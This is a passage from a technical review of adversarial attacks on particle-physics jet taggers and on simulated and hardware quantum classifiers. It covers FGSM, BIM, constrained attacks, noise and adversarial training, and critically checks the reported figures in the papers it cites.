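RobustParT, an earlier Particle Transformer, did worse than DeepJet at the two higher mistag rates. UParT did not, but the taggers differ in architecture, inputs and training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of adversarial training on performance. De Moor's comparison of otherwise identical networks is better evidence that R-NGM reduces performance only slightly.

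None of these figures shows whether UParT agrees better with recorded data. In December 2024, De Moor was still waiting for the calibration results that would settle the question, and expected the tagger to need scale factors in any case. De Moor had also chosen the largest ε that did not harm performance in simulation, and that value may be smaller or larger than the simulation's real errors.

### Attacks that respect physical constraints

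Another way to answer the objection is to restrict the attack to changes that physicists could plausibly have missed. Requiring each input's histogram to stay the same is not enough. Suppose two features each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, and they always agree in signal jets but always disagree in background jets. Flipping the sign of the second feature in every jet leaves both histograms unchanged but makes signal jets look like background and background jets look like signal. In an equal mixture of the two kinds of jet, even the joint distribution of the features stays the same. Only a sample rich in one kind of jet would reveal the change, which is one reason physicists calibrate taggers on such samples.

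*Shapes are not enough* (2026) introduces CONSERVAttack, which searches for changes that fool a network while keeping each feature's distribution and the correlations between features within their uncertainties. The first version preserves linear correlations, and an extension also preserves non-linear dependence. The attack can still find combinations that no detector fault would produce, but standard comparisons of data with simulation would not rule them out.

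The paper also proposes a rule for deciding when a vulnerability should add to a measurement's uncertainty. Physicists first run a detector for adversarial examples and count the attacks that get past it. They need no extra uncertainty if the effect of those attacks is within the known systematic uncertainties and the detector flags similar shares of recorded and simulated events. Otherwise they look for a physical cause and consider adding an uncertainty if they find none.

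*Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics* (2026) attacks a graph network that separates quark jets from gluon jets. It compares the inputs before and after the attack, both as histograms and event by event, and finds minimal distortion in each case. The event-by-event comparison is stricter because large changes in opposite directions can cancel in a histogram.

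A constrained attack is only as realistic as its model of the uncertainties. *MiniFool* (2025) uses a minimiser to search for perturbations under such a model and tests the attack on DeepJet with public CMS data. Changes below 0.02% of the normalised inputs had only a marginal effect. However, the uncertainty model in this test only scaled each input's value, so the 0.02% threshold has no physical interpretation and can't be compared with the detector's precision.

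## A simulated quantum classifier under both attacks

In 2020, Lu and colleagues adapted FGSM and BIM to act on quantum states and used them to attack classifiers that are quantum circuits, unlike the conventional neural networks that classify phases and jets. They simulated the circuits on a conventional computer, which gave the attacker exact probabilities and gradients.

### The circuit and the digits

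The main task was to tell handwritten 1s from 9s. Lu and colleagues shrank the MNIST images from 28 × 28 to 16 × 16 pixels and used amplitude encoding to fit the 256 pixel values into eight qubits. A ninth qubit starts in the state |1⟩ and carries the output.

The circuit repeats a layer that rotates every qubit three times, about the z, x and z axes, by trainable angles and links the qubits with controlled-NOT gates, each of which flips one qubit if another is 1. Ten such layers on nine qubits have 10 × 9 × 3 = 270 angles. A second classifier, for the digits 1, 3, 7 and 9, needs two output qubits and has 40 layers with 1,200 angles in total.

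After training on 11,633 images, the two-digit classifier labelled 98% of 2,144 test images correctly. The four-digit classifier reached 91.6%. But in the paper's two-digit examples, the classifier gives the right label a probability only somewhat above 78%, and in one four-digit example the probability is 41%. A small change in the output is enough to flip the label of such an image.

### Gradients in simulation and on a device

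For fixed angles, the probability g of a label is a quadratic function of the input amplitudes,

g(x) = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

where the numbers Aᵢⱼ depend only on the trained circuit. Adding δ to the amplitudes gives, before any renormalisation,

g(x + δ) = g(x) + 2 Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ xᵢ δⱼ + Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ δᵢ δⱼ

The gradient accounts for the middle term but not the last one, which can be as large as the squared length of δ. For a sign step on 256 amplitudes, this squared length is 256ε², or 0.23 at ε = 0.03 and 2.56 at ε = 0.1. Since probabilities range from 0 to 1, the gradient may poorly predict the effect of a step of ε = 0.1.

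A simulator stores every amplitude, so Lu and colleagues could use automatic differentiation, in which software applies the chain rule gate by gate and computes all the derivatives to machine precision. Nobody can read the amplitudes on a real device, so researchers usually use the parameter-shift rule instead, which is the half-difference formula for gate angles.

Lu and colleagues write this rule for the loss, but it holds for expectation values, which is how Li and Deng state it. The probability g of the true label is an expectation value, while the loss −log g is not. The operator therefore has to measure g at the original angle as well and apply the chain rule:

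∂L/∂θ = −(1/g) × ½ [g(θ + π/2) − g(θ − π/2)]

For a single qubit with g = (1 + cos θ)/2 and θ = π/3, g is 0.75, its shifted values are 0.067 and 0.933, and the derivative of the loss is 0.433/0.75 = 0.577. Half the difference between the shifted losses is 1.317, more than twice the correct derivative. Its sign is still correct because the loss always falls as g rises, so the mistake would not change a sign attack on one image.

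The parameter-shift rule needs two circuit settings per angle, or 540 for the two-digit classifier and 2,400 for the four-digit one. Estimating a probability to within about 0.01 takes up to 2,500 runs, so one gradient for one image could take 1.35 million runs on the two-digit classifier. Measuring g at two nearby angles and dividing the difference by the gap needs just as many settings and is more sensitive to errors, as Li and Deng point out. With angles 0.1 apart, an error of 0.01 in each measured value becomes an error of about 0.14 in the derivative, compared with 0.007 under the parameter-shift rule.

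Training needs those derivatives, which are taken with respect to the circuit's own angles. An attacker needs derivatives with respect to the input, whose amplitudes aren't gate angles. The attacker can instead differentiate with respect to the angles of the circuit that prepares the input state. A general state with 256 real amplitudes has 255 free parameters, so each gradient requires at least 510 settings.

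### Sign steps on a quantum state

The quantum version of FGSM adds a sign step to the amplitudes and then restores the state to length 1:

x′ = π[x + ε sign(∇ₓL(x, y))]

Here π stands for division by the vector's length. The quantum version of BIM repeats this T times with a smaller step:

xₖ₊₁ = π[xₖ + α sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y))], with α = ε/T

Ordinary BIM clips every component to within ε of its original value, whereas π only renormalises. The T steps add up to at most ε per component, but dividing by the state's length moves the components again. For example, if a step of 0.1 changes the amplitudes (0.8, 0.6) to (0.7, 0.7), renormalising gives (0.707, 0.707), so the second amplitude has moved by 0.107 rather than 0.1. If the step raises both amplitudes instead, (0.9, 0.7) becomes (0.789, 0.614), which is close to the original state because renormalising cancels the part of the step that points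 along the state.

The pseudocode for BIM also lists upper and lower bounds among its inputs but never applies them. Most pixels in a digit are black and have an amplitude of zero, and a sign step can push such an amplitude to −ε. A negative amplitude is valid in a quantum state but doesn't correspond to any pixel brightness. Someone who controlled only the image file therefore could not make all the changes these attacks make, although Lu and colleagues treat changing the image and changing the encoded state as equivalent.

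In most of the experiments, Lu and colleagues fixed the step size α and varied the number of iterations T. Because α = ε/T, the budget ε grows with every iteration. A plot of accuracy against iterations therefore doesn't show how much of the attack's effect comes from recomputing the gradient and how much from moving further.

### What a given fidelity allows

Since the budget is loose, fidelity better measures how far an attack has moved the state. It also limits how much the attack can change the classifier's output, because the probability of any measurement outcome can differ between two pure states with fidelity F by at most √(1 − F). This limit is 10 percentage points at F = 0.99, 32 at F = 0.9 and 50 at F = 0.75. With two labels, an attack at F = 0.9 can change an image's predicted label only if the classifier gave the right label a probability below 82%.

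One published example doesn't fit this limit. Lu and colleagues show four digits that the classifier labelled correctly with a probability above 78% before a BIM attack and incorrectly with about 73% after it. The probability of the correct label must therefore have fallen by at least 51 percentage points. But they report an average fidelity of 0.916, which allows an average fall of at most 29 points. The average may come from a larger set of images, or one of the figures may be wrong.

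A change can be visible even when the fidelity is high. In a digit with 50 fully lit pixels and 206 black ones, each lit pixel has an amplitude of 1/√50, or 0.141, so a step of 0.03 changes every pixel by 21% of full brightness. People would almost certainly notice a change that large, which is close to the budget of 0.25 in the 2014 MNIST experiments.

### Results on the digits

The main white-box results, for untargeted attacks, were:

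| Digits | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Average fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | FGSM, one step of 0.03 | 0.0% | 0.901 |
| 1 and 9 | BIM, three steps of 0.1 | 15.6% | 0.923 |
| 1, 3, 7 and 9 | FGSM, one step of 0.05 | 0.0% | 0.528 |
| 1, 3, 7 and 9 | BIM, three steps of 0.1 | 23.7% | 0.943 |

A classifier guessing between two labels would still get about half the images right, so an accuracy of zero means the attack did more than disrupt the classifier. It must have moved every image to the wrong side of the decision boundary.

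FGSM appears to beat BIM in both tasks, although BIM's nominal budget is 0.3 and FGSM's is 0.03 or 0.05. This would break the rule that an iterative attack should do at least as well as a single-step attack when its budget is at least as large. However, the fidelities don't match the stated step sizes, which suggests a different explanation.

The following check does not appear in the paper. A sign step on 256 amplitudes has length 16ε, so by the earlier formula a step at right angles to the state gives a fidelity of 1/(1 + 256ε²). The overlap |⟨ψ|φ⟩| is the square root of the fidelity.

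| Attack as stated | Reported fidelity | Calculated overlap | Calculated overlap squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 0.03, two digits | 0.901 | 0.902 | 0.813 |
| FGSM, 0.05, four digits | 0.528 | 0.781 | 0.610 |
| BIM, three steps of 0.1, two digits | 0.923 | at most 0.59 | at most 0.35 |
| BIM, three steps of 0.1, four digits | 0.943 | at most 0.59 | at most 0.35 |

The first row matches the overlap without squaring, although Lu and colleagues define fidelity with the square. Four more FGSM results with a step of 0.03, from their targeted attacks, have fidelities between 0.899 and 0.902. That makes a coincidence unlikely, and it also suggests that the steps really are nearly at right angles to the states. (Without the square, the 0.916 of the earlier example would allow a loss of 40 points, which is still too little.)

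The BIM rows don't match under either definition. A single step of 0.1 cuts the overlap to 0.53, and three steps can't undo that. The figure of 0.59 is for the best case, in which every step reverses the one before. A step that mainly brightened the lit pixels would preserve more overlap, but a mostly black image has too few lit pixels for this to bring the overlap near 0.92.

Steps of 0.01 would fit both reported values, since three of them leave an overlap between 0.90 and 0.99, depending on how often they reverse. Alternatively, the 0.1 may refer to pixel brightness before the division by the image's length, which comes to 0.014 in amplitude for the digit with 50 lit pixels. In the four-digit FGSM row, the stated 0.05 may be a misprint for 0.1, which would give an overlap of 0.530, almost exactly the reported 0.528. The January 2020 preprint and the August journal version print the same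 figures, and neither mentions released code that could show which step sizes were used.

### Why FGSM's lead is not a ranking

The two attacks moved the states by different distances, whatever the true step sizes were. In the four-digit task, fidelities of 0.528 for FGSM and 0.943 for BIM mean that FGSM's perturbation was about four times as long as BIM's, whether fidelity is defined as the overlap or its square. FGSM's perturbation was probably longer, as a vector, than the original image, so it isn't surprising that no image kept its label. The result doesn't show how the classifier would respond to a small attack.

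The two-digit comparison is closer, since 0.901 and 0.923 correspond to lengths of about 0.48 and 0.42. If BIM's steps were 0.01, both attacks had a budget of 0.03 and the comparison was nominally almost fair. But three steps are too few, because an amplitude that changes direction even once ends at a third of its allowed distance. In a separate run on a 20-layer circuit, accuracy on the two digits reached zero after five BIM iterations, while the average fidelity was still above 0.73.

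The results of the targeted attacks suggest the opposite. Lu and colleagues attacked a ten-layer classifier of four digits, each time trying to make it classify all the images of the other digits as one target digit.

| Target digit | Accuracy, BIM, three steps of 0.05 | Accuracy, FGSM, one step of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 10.9% |
| 7 | 2.7% | 15.7% |
| 9 | 0.0% | 11.9% |

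BIM left the lower accuracy for three of the four targets, and it did so at higher fidelity, about 0.94 against 0.90. (These are accuracies, not targeted success rates. Lu and colleagues take an accuracy of zero to mean that the classifier gave every image the target label, but it shows only that no image kept its true one.)

A fair ranking would compare the accuracies at equal fidelity and run BIM until its loss levelled off. With two labels, it would be even better to score each attack by how close it came to the worst state at a given fidelity. Finding that state is a standard problem that a computer can solve exactly for 256 amplitudes, because the output probability is quadratic in the amplitudes.

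Lu and colleagues also found that deeper circuits kept more accuracy after the same one to four BIM steps, and concluded that larger models are more robust. They cite a similar finding for neural networks. But with so few steps, we can't tell whether a deeper circuit resists the attack or just takes more steps to break.

### Attacks by local rotations

Changing 256 amplitudes independently would take a complicated operation on all eight qubits at once, which is hard to carry out precisely in a laboratory. Lu and colleagues call these additive attacks and compare them with functional attacks, in which the attacker only rotates each qubit separately by a small amount before the classifier runs. With three angles per qubit, that leaves 24 numbers to choose instead of 256. The sign step now acts on the rotation angles:

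ω = ε sign(∇L), where the gradient is taken with respect to the angles ω

This version suits a real device because the inputs to the attack are ordinary gate angles. The parameter-shift rule therefore applies directly and needs 48 circuit settings per gradient.

Local rotations change the state more but fool the classifier less. After six BIM iterations with a step of 0.1, accuracy on the two digits was still about 14%, although average fidelity had fallen to 0.2. Fidelity falls this far partly because small changes to separate qubits compound. For a state without entanglement, a fidelity of 0.82 on each of eight qubits gives an overall fidelity of 0.82⁸, or about 0.2. A layer of rotations can also reach only a small set of states, which may not include those that fool the classifier most efficiently. Iterating seems to have helped here, because the plotted accuracies for single steps of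 up to 0.6 stay above roughly 60%.

### Topological images and Ising ground states

The second data set consisted of simulated images of a cold-atom cloud, each labeled with a topological invariant (the Chern number) equal to 0 or 1. The ten-layer classifier had an accuracy of around 90%. Three BIM steps of 0.01 lowered that to 31.6% at a fidelity of 0.988, and one FGSM step of 0.03 lowered it to 6.3% at a fidelity of 0.952.

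This is the only pair of results in which the stated settings give both attacks the same total step size, 0.03 per amplitude. The fidelities look plausible for those steps. FGSM still moved the states about twice as far, since many of BIM's steps must have cancelled. The paper's plot of the BIM attack is hard to reconcile with the table, because it shows accuracy falling below 40% only after about six iterations, not three.

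Lu and colleagues suggest that a topological label should be harder to attack because it depends on global properties and tolerates local changes. But they don't report recomputing the Chern number from the altered images, a check that Jiang and colleagues made on the invariant of a sample that fooled a neural network. The altered images look the same to the eye, but this is weaker evidence that the phase is unchanged than a recomputed Chern number would be.

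The third data set needed no encoding because its inputs were already quantum states. They were the ground states, or lowest-energy states, of a chain of eight spins in a magnetic field across the chain. An infinite chain is in the ferromagnetic phase at field strengths below 1 and in the paramagnetic phase above 1. The classifier learned to tell the phases apart by training on 1,182 states with field strengths from 0 to 2, and it labelled about 98% of 395 test states correctly. Ten BIM steps of 0.05 reduced its accuracy to zero, even for states far from the transition. FGSM with steps between 0.1 and 1 also reduced its accuracy to zero.

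It is hard to say what the right label of an attacked state is. The altered state is generally not the ground state for any field strength, so the rule used to label the training data doesn't apply to it. High fidelity to the original state doesn't establish that the label is unchanged either. In a chain of only eight spins, the ground state changes smoothly with the field, so the ground states just below and just above a field strength of 1 have a fidelity close to 1 but opposite labels. States from deep within a phase make more convincing adversarial examples, provided that the attack leaves their fidelity high.

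Some altered states fool many circuits at once. In *Universal Adversarial Examples and Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers*, Gong and Deng (2021) trained eight quantum classifiers of different designs and attacked them with the quantum version of BIM, using steps of 0.02. They show altered images of a 1 and a 9, with fidelities of about 96%, that all eight misclassify. On the spin-chain states, an attacker with full knowledge of three classifiers could fool all three with 37% of the test states at a perturbation strength of 0.18. The share was smaller when the attacker knew only one of the three.

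Gong and Deng also looked for a single perturbation that works on every input, using one extra layer of gates in front of a classifier. As the perturbation grew stronger, accuracy fell quickly and then stayed at about 50%. With two equally common labels, a classifier that gave every input the same label would also score 50%. The attacks that take accuracy to zero evidently do so because they fit the perturbation to each input.

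### Comparison with random noise

Lu and colleagues tested whether any disturbance of the same size would lower accuracy as much as an attack. They applied depolarising noise, a common model of hardware errors, in which each qubit has a total probability β of undergoing one of three random errors. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the loss of fidelity, without the sudden drop that the attacks cause. At the strongest noise they plot, β = 0.2, the chance that all eight data qubits are free of errors is only 0.8⁸, or 17%, yet the two-digit classifier was still roughly 60% accurate. FGSM had reduced a similar circuit's accuracy to zero at a reported fidelity of 0.901.

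The contrast is large enough to show that the direction of an attack matters. Depolarising noise is an imperfect control, though, because it differs from a sign step in kind as well as in direction. Moving each amplitude up or down by 0.03 at random would have isolated the gradient's contribution.

### Adversarial training

To defend the classifier, Lu and colleagues generated new attacks on 20,000 training images in every epoch, using three BIM steps of 0.05. They trained a ten-layer circuit on the clean and attacked images together. After 100 epochs, accuracy was above 98% on both clean and attacked images. Training on attacked images worked noticeably better than adding images with random noise.

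The test used the same attack as the training. Lu and colleagues warn that the classifier may do well only against that attack, and that gradient masking can make a classifier trained this way look more robust to white-box attacks than it is to black-box ones. They give no figures for a second attack. When accuracy under attack is as high as accuracy on clean images, the attack has stopped working, but this doesn't show that the classifier is robust, since Pan's collapsed network also withstood a three-step attack without being robust. A longer attack, or examples transferred from another circuit, would have been a better test.

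### Transfer from classical networks

An attacker without a quantum computer might fool a quantum classifier with adversarial examples made on an ordinary neural network. Lu and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one on the same four digits and attacked each with full knowledge of its weights. They then tested the quantum classifier, which had 92.0% accuracy on clean images, on the altered images.

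| Network attacked | Attack | That network's accuracy | Quantum classifier's accuracy | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | FGSM, one step of 0.3 | 0.6% | 51.6% | 40.4 |
| Convolutional | BIM, steps of 0.01 | 0.07% | 66.4% | 25.6 |
| Convolutional | Momentum method, ten steps of 0.06 | 0.7% | 62.3% | 29.7 |
| Fully connected | FGSM, one step of 0.3 | 1.0% | 56.8% | 35.2 |
| Fully connected | BIM, steps of 0.01 | 0.6% | 68.1% | 23.9 |
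| Fully connected | Momentum method, ten steps of 0.06 | 0.8% | 59.9% | 32.1 |

(The 0.07% is probably a misprint for 0.7%. The paper gives the fall in that network's accuracy as 98.2 points from 98.9%.)

FGSM transferred best from both networks and BIM worst, the same order Kurakin and colleagues found between two image networks. BIM may again have overfitted to the network it was built on, but the budgets may also have been unequal. In both versions of the paper, the table gives BIM 50 iterations and the appendix gives it ten. Ten steps of 0.01 can change a pixel by at most 0.1, a third of FGSM's 0.3, and a smaller perturbation would be expected to do less harm to another model. Fifty steps could exceed 0.3 unless the total change was limited, and the paper doesn't state a limit. Fifty is more likely, because BIM damaged the networks it was built on about as much as FGSM did, which would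 be surprising at a third of the budget.

Lu and colleagues treat the fall in accuracy as the share of adversarial examples that transfer, and find it surprisingly high for two such different kinds of model. But some of the fall may occur simply because a change of 0.3 to every pixel is a large disturbance for a classifier that gives the right label only modest probabilities. The paper reports neither the fidelity of the transferred images nor the quantum classifier's accuracy under random changes of the same size. Without that accuracy figure, we cannot tell how many of the 40 points come from weaknesses the two models share.

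## Attacks run on quantum hardware

Lu and colleagues simulated their classifiers without gate errors and calculated the output probabilities exactly. On a real processor, gates make errors, and the operator has to estimate each probability from a limited number of runs. An attack computed in simulation may therefore fail on the device, much as some adversarial ImageNet images stopped fooling a classifier after being printed and photographed.

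### Ten superconducting qubits

Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental quantum adversarial learning with programmable superconducting qubits*, trained and attacked a classifier on a chain of ten superconducting qubits. The average error was below 0.06% for a gate on one qubit and below 0.6% for a gate on two. The classifier had to tell MRI scans of hands from MRI scans of breasts, each reduced to 16 × 16 pixels. (The paper's opening illustration shows a malignant scan relabelled as benign, but this classifier made no such diagnosis.)

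Amplitude encoding needs a long circuit to prepare the input state, and errors build up with every gate. Ren and colleagues instead spread the pixels throughout a circuit with 26 layers of rotations on ten qubits. Each of the 260 rotation angles is the sum of a scaled pixel value and a trainable number. They trained the circuit with parameter-shift gradients measured on the chip. The trained circuit correctly labelled 92% of 500 training images and 97% of 100 test images.

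They computed the attacks on a conventional computer, with full knowledge of the trained angles, and then ran the altered images on the chip. The attack climbs the loss with Adam, a common training algorithm that keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square. Adam moves each pixel by

α × (average gradient) / √(average squared gradient)

Adam's first step is the same as BIM's, but later steps differ. If a pixel's gradient is 0.5 and then −0.1, BIM returns the pixel to its starting value. Adam, at its usual settings, moves the pixel up by α and then by about 0.5α more, because the average gradient is still positive.

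A more important difference from BIM is that the published algorithm never clips the image to keep the perturbation within a budget ε. Ren and colleagues require the perturbation to stay in a small region but give no numerical limit for images, so readers cannot compare their result with one obtained at a known ε.

The paper presents two kinds of adversarial image, one that can change any pixel and one that changes only the pixels the pictured object covers. On the chip, the classifier mislabelled all 50 whole-image examples tested, which puts the true success rate above about 93% with 95% confidence. The attacked scans printed in the paper look almost unchanged, but most are of the object-only kind, so the evidence that the changes are hard to see comes largely from a different attack than the one used to measure the success rate.

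Ren and colleagues also tried a defence. They generated adversarial examples against the original classifier, mixed them with the clean images and trained a new classifier from random starting values. After about 25 epochs, its accuracy was close to 100% on both clean and adversarial images. But the adversarial images had been built against the original classifier, so this tested the new one only against transferred attacks. They report no white-box attack on the new classifier.

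### Attacks on states prepared on the chip

In a second task, the inputs were quantum states. The qubits started in an alternating pattern of 0s and 1s and interacted for about 400 nanoseconds in a field that varied from site to site. If the field's strength V is less than twice the coupling g between neighbours, the pattern fades and the state counts as thermal. Above that threshold, the pattern persists and the state counts as localised. Ren and colleagues trained the classifier on states far from the transition, with V/g below 1 or above 4, and accuracy was nearly perfect.

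To attack a state, they rotated each qubit by three small angles before the interaction began. They wrote each angle as 0.5 sin ψ and adjusted ψ, which kept every angle within 0.5 radians without clipping. This time they measured the attack's gradients on the chip. Of 20 randomly chosen training states shown in the paper, the classifier mislabelled all ten localised ones and five of the ten thermal ones. With only ten states of each kind, the 95% intervals for the error rates are wide, at 72–100% for localised states and 24–76% for thermal states.

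The true label is clearer here than in the simulated attacks on spin-chain ground states because it depends on V/g, which the attacker does not change. Measurements also showed that the pattern persisted in the attacked localised states and vanished in the attacked thermal ones. The limit on the angles is loose, though. Two of the three rotations are about the same axis and can add up to 1 radian, which can reduce the fidelity to 0.77 for one qubit and to 0.77¹⁰, or about 0.07, for all ten.

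### FGSM on an IBM processor

*FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues, 2026) tests FGSM itself, with stated perturbation budgets, on Fez, IBM's cloud-accessible 156-qubit superconducting processor. The classifier distinguishes ordinary network traffic from a denial-of-service attack, which floods a server with requests.

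Each traffic record has 78 features. Ajmal and colleagues reduced these to four with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations that vary most, and rescaled each one to run from 0 to π. Each of the four numbers sets the rotation angle of one qubit. Three layers with 24 trainable angles follow, and then the first qubit is measured. Its expectation value ⟨Z⟩ runs from −1 (always measured as 1) to +1 (always measured as 0), and the classifier labels traffic as ordinary if the value is positive and malicious if it is negative. The best of five training runs reached 92.2% accuracy on 500 test samples.

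FGSM changes the four angles, so ε is in radians. An ε of 0.30 is 9.5% of the range, and 0.50 is 16%. The encoding turns an angle x into the amplitudes cos(x/2) and sin(x/2), so shifting all four angles by ε gives a fidelity of cos⁸(ε/2) between the original and altered states, or 0.91 at 0.30 and 0.78 at 0.50. An attacker who controlled only the network traffic would still have to find packets that produce the altered angles, a problem the experiment doesn't address.

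Ajmal and colleagues built the adversarial examples on a noiseless simulator and tested them unchanged on Fez, running each circuit 1,024 times. They chose 50 malicious samples that the simulated classifier labelled correctly. An attack counted as a success only if Fez labelled the original correctly and the altered version wrongly.

| Budget ε | Success in simulation | Success on Fez | 95% interval on Fez |
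|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 30% | 28% | 17–42% |
| 0.50 | 70% | 74% | 60–84% |

The totals differ by one sample at the smaller budget and two at the larger. Fez labelled all 50 originals correctly, so device errors on unaltered inputs did not inflate the count. Translating the circuit into the chip's own gates raised the number of two-qubit gates from 12 to between 27 and 42, so the processor ran a longer circuit than the simulator.

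Fifty samples are too few to rule out a moderate loss of attack success on hardware. At ε = 0.30, the data are compatible with a true success rate on Fez as low as 17%, little more than half the simulated rate. They do show that errors on this device do not defeat most attacks built in simulation.

### Decision margin

Ajmal and colleagues define the decision margin as the median size of ⟨Z⟩ over correctly labelled samples. The classifier described above had a margin of 0.54 on malicious traffic. They trained a second classifier with the same circuit and data but a different optimiser. Its margin was only 0.07, although its accuracy was still 86.8%. They attacked both classifiers in simulation, using FGSM and random noise within the same budget.

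The second column below is calculated from the same fidelity limit as before, which is √(1 − F) for a probability and therefore 2√(1 − F) for ⟨Z⟩. This calculation does not appear in the paper.

| ε | Largest possible change in ⟨Z⟩ | Margin 0.07: FGSM | Margin 0.07: noise | Margin 0.54: FGSM | Margin 0.54: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 48.9% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 53.3% | 11.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
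| 0.20 | 0.40 | 60.0% | 17.3% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 91.1% | 26.7% | 71.7% | 3.5% |

At ε = 0.05, no attack can flip a sample whose ⟨Z⟩ is more than 0.10 from zero. More than half of the narrow-margin classifier's samples are closer than that, and FGSM flipped 22 of 45. A typical sample of the wide-margin classifier is 0.54 from zero, so flipping it would take an ε of at least about 0.27. The 0% in the wide-margin column therefore reflects real robustness to small changes, and a stronger attack at the same ε would have gained little.

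Ajmal and colleagues claim only that margin is associated with exposure. The two classifiers differ in optimiser as well as margin, so either could be responsible. As a control, they tested 18 classifiers from different stages of training with a single optimiser. The margins ranged only from 0.22 to 0.75, never near 0.07, and showed no consistent relation to attack success. The two original classifiers also differ in the errors they make, despite their similar overall accuracies. Before any attack, the narrow-margin classifier missed 15 of 60 malicious samples, while the wide-margin one missed none.

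The limit on ⟨Z⟩ guarantees that a sample with a large ⟨Z⟩ is safe from a small enough change, whatever the optimiser. A sample close to the boundary can also be safe if it lies in a region where the output hardly responds to the input.

Part of FGSM's 24-fold advantage over random noise at ε = 0.05 comes from its larger perturbations. FGSM moves every angle by the full ε unless the angle reaches the end of its range, whereas the noise is uniform between −ε and ε, so its typical size is only 0.58ε. The two therefore differ in size as well as in whether the gradient guides them, although Ajmal and colleagues say that only the guidance differs.

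They also conclude that keeping the model secret is a meaningful part of a defence. But with four features, FGSM has only 2⁴ = 16 possible sign steps, so an attacker who can submit inputs and see the labels could try them all and do at least as well as FGSM without any gradient. Secrecy would matter far more for a classifier with hundreds of features.

### Does device noise protect a classifier?

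Some theoretical work suggests that noise should help protect quantum classifiers from attacks. *Quantum noise protects quantum classifiers against adversaries* (Du, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) proves that depolarising noise gives a robustness bound against every possible attacker. The proof uses differential privacy, a guarantee that similar inputs produce each outcome with similar probability. Suppose the noise ensures that no permitted perturbation changes any probability by more than a factor of 1.2. A label with a probability of 0.6 then keeps at least 0.5, and its rival can rise from 0.4 to at most 0.48, so the prediction doesn't change.

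Ajmal and colleagues found the opposite tendency in simulation. They added depolarising noise with error probability p after every gate, trained new classifiers at each noise level and attacked them at ε = 0.30.

| Error per gate p | Accuracy | Decision margin | FGSM success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2% | 0.54 | 33.3% | 23–46% |
| 0.001 | 89.1% | 0.46 | 36.7% | 26–49% |
| 0.01 | 88.9% | 0.32 | 36.7% | 26–49% |
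| 0.05 | 88.2% | 0.06 | 53.3% | 41–65% |

Accuracy barely changes while the margin falls to a ninth of its original value, so someone who checked only accuracy would miss the change. The rise in attack success comes almost entirely from the last row. Fez has typical error rates of around 0.0001 for one-qubit gates and 0.001 for two-qubit gates, and Razavi-Far and colleagues give the usual range for qubits as 0.0001 to 0.01. At those rates the attack succeeded on two more samples out of 60, which could be chance.

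The smaller margin doesn't by itself explain the rise at p = 0.05. If noise divides every output by nine, a clean sample goes from 0.54 to 0.06 and its attacked copy from −0.09 to −0.01. Both keep their signs, so the attack succeeds exactly as often as before. Ajmal and colleagues make this point and infer that, apart from this scaling, the samples must also have moved closer to the boundary. Training under heavy noise may instead have happened to find a more fragile solution. Ajmal and colleagues trained three classifiers at each noise level, on only 400 samples, and their accuracies had a standard deviation of 7 to 11 percentage points.

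The same argument limits what a proof of protection shows. Suppose the noise replaces the final state with a completely random one some fixed fraction of the time. If the output probabilities are known exactly, the noisy classifier gives every input the same label as the noiseless one, so the same adversarial examples fool both. The noise may make a guarantee easier to prove without removing any adversarial examples.

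Noise can make wrong labels more likely when the number of runs is limited. With 1,024 runs, the estimate of ⟨Z⟩ has a standard error of about 0.03. This is harmless when ⟨Z⟩ is 0.54, but when ⟨Z⟩ is 0.06, chance alone would give the wrong label about 3% of the time. Making the standard error as small relative to 0.06 as it was to 0.54 would take about 81 times as many runs.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor*, argue from an experiment that noise helps make a quantum classifier robust. Their 20-qubit classifier distinguished the handwritten letters Q and T with 96% test accuracy, and they measured the attack's gradients on the device. To save time, they attacked only the 15% of pixels with the largest average gradients. Those pixels account for about 90% of the gradient's ℓ₁ norm and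 therefore of the attack's predicted effect.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues score robustness by how much the attack changes ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of one of the two labels, and prove that depolarising noise makes this change smaller. If the noiseless ⟨Z⟩ is 0.5 and noise halves it, this sensitivity falls by 60%. But noise also halves the distance the output must move to flip the label. Since the attack moves the output half as far, the label flips at the same ε, and the classifier is no harder to fool despite its better score. They liken the effect to gradient masking and describe the noisy circuit as less responsive to all changes, whether adversarial or not.

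Their measurements don't establish a benefit either. On a scale where higher is more robust, the device scored 0.0089 after ordinary training. Noiseless simulations of ten smaller quantum classifiers, apparently also trained in the ordinary way, scored between 0.040 and 0.105. The paper contrasts these simulated scores with the score of about 0.33 that the device reached only after adversarial training.

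The paper also reports how far the output qubit's state had changed when increasing ε flipped the label. This change exceeded a theoretical minimum by only 0.003, and the paper concludes that the attack is close to optimal. The small gap shows that the output state moved almost directly to the decision boundary. It doesn't show whether a smaller change to the image would have flipped the label, because the change in the 20-qubit input wasn't measured.

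Real devices also have errors that shift outputs instead of shrinking them. The 20 qubits in this experiment gave the correct reading 95.8% of the time in state 0 but only 89.3% of the time in state 1. Without correction, a true ⟨Z⟩ of −0.05 would read as +0.02, which changes the label. Zhang, Chen and colleagues correct for these readout errors, which the noise simulations of Ajmal and colleagues omit. *Realizing Quantum Adversarial Defense on a Trapped-ion Quantum Processor* (2025), which tests a defence against attacked MNIST images on hardware, also separates several components of the noise instead of treating it all as depolarising.

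How much noise a classifier tolerates depends on its circuit. *SoK* (2025), a critical evaluation of quantum machine learning under attack, found that depolarising noise at p = 0.01 severely reduced accuracy, whereas the intrusion detector of Ajmal and colleagues lost almost no accuracy at that level. The results are compatible because shallow circuits with angle encoding held up best in the *SoK* tests, and the intrusion detector is such a circuit, with only four qubits.

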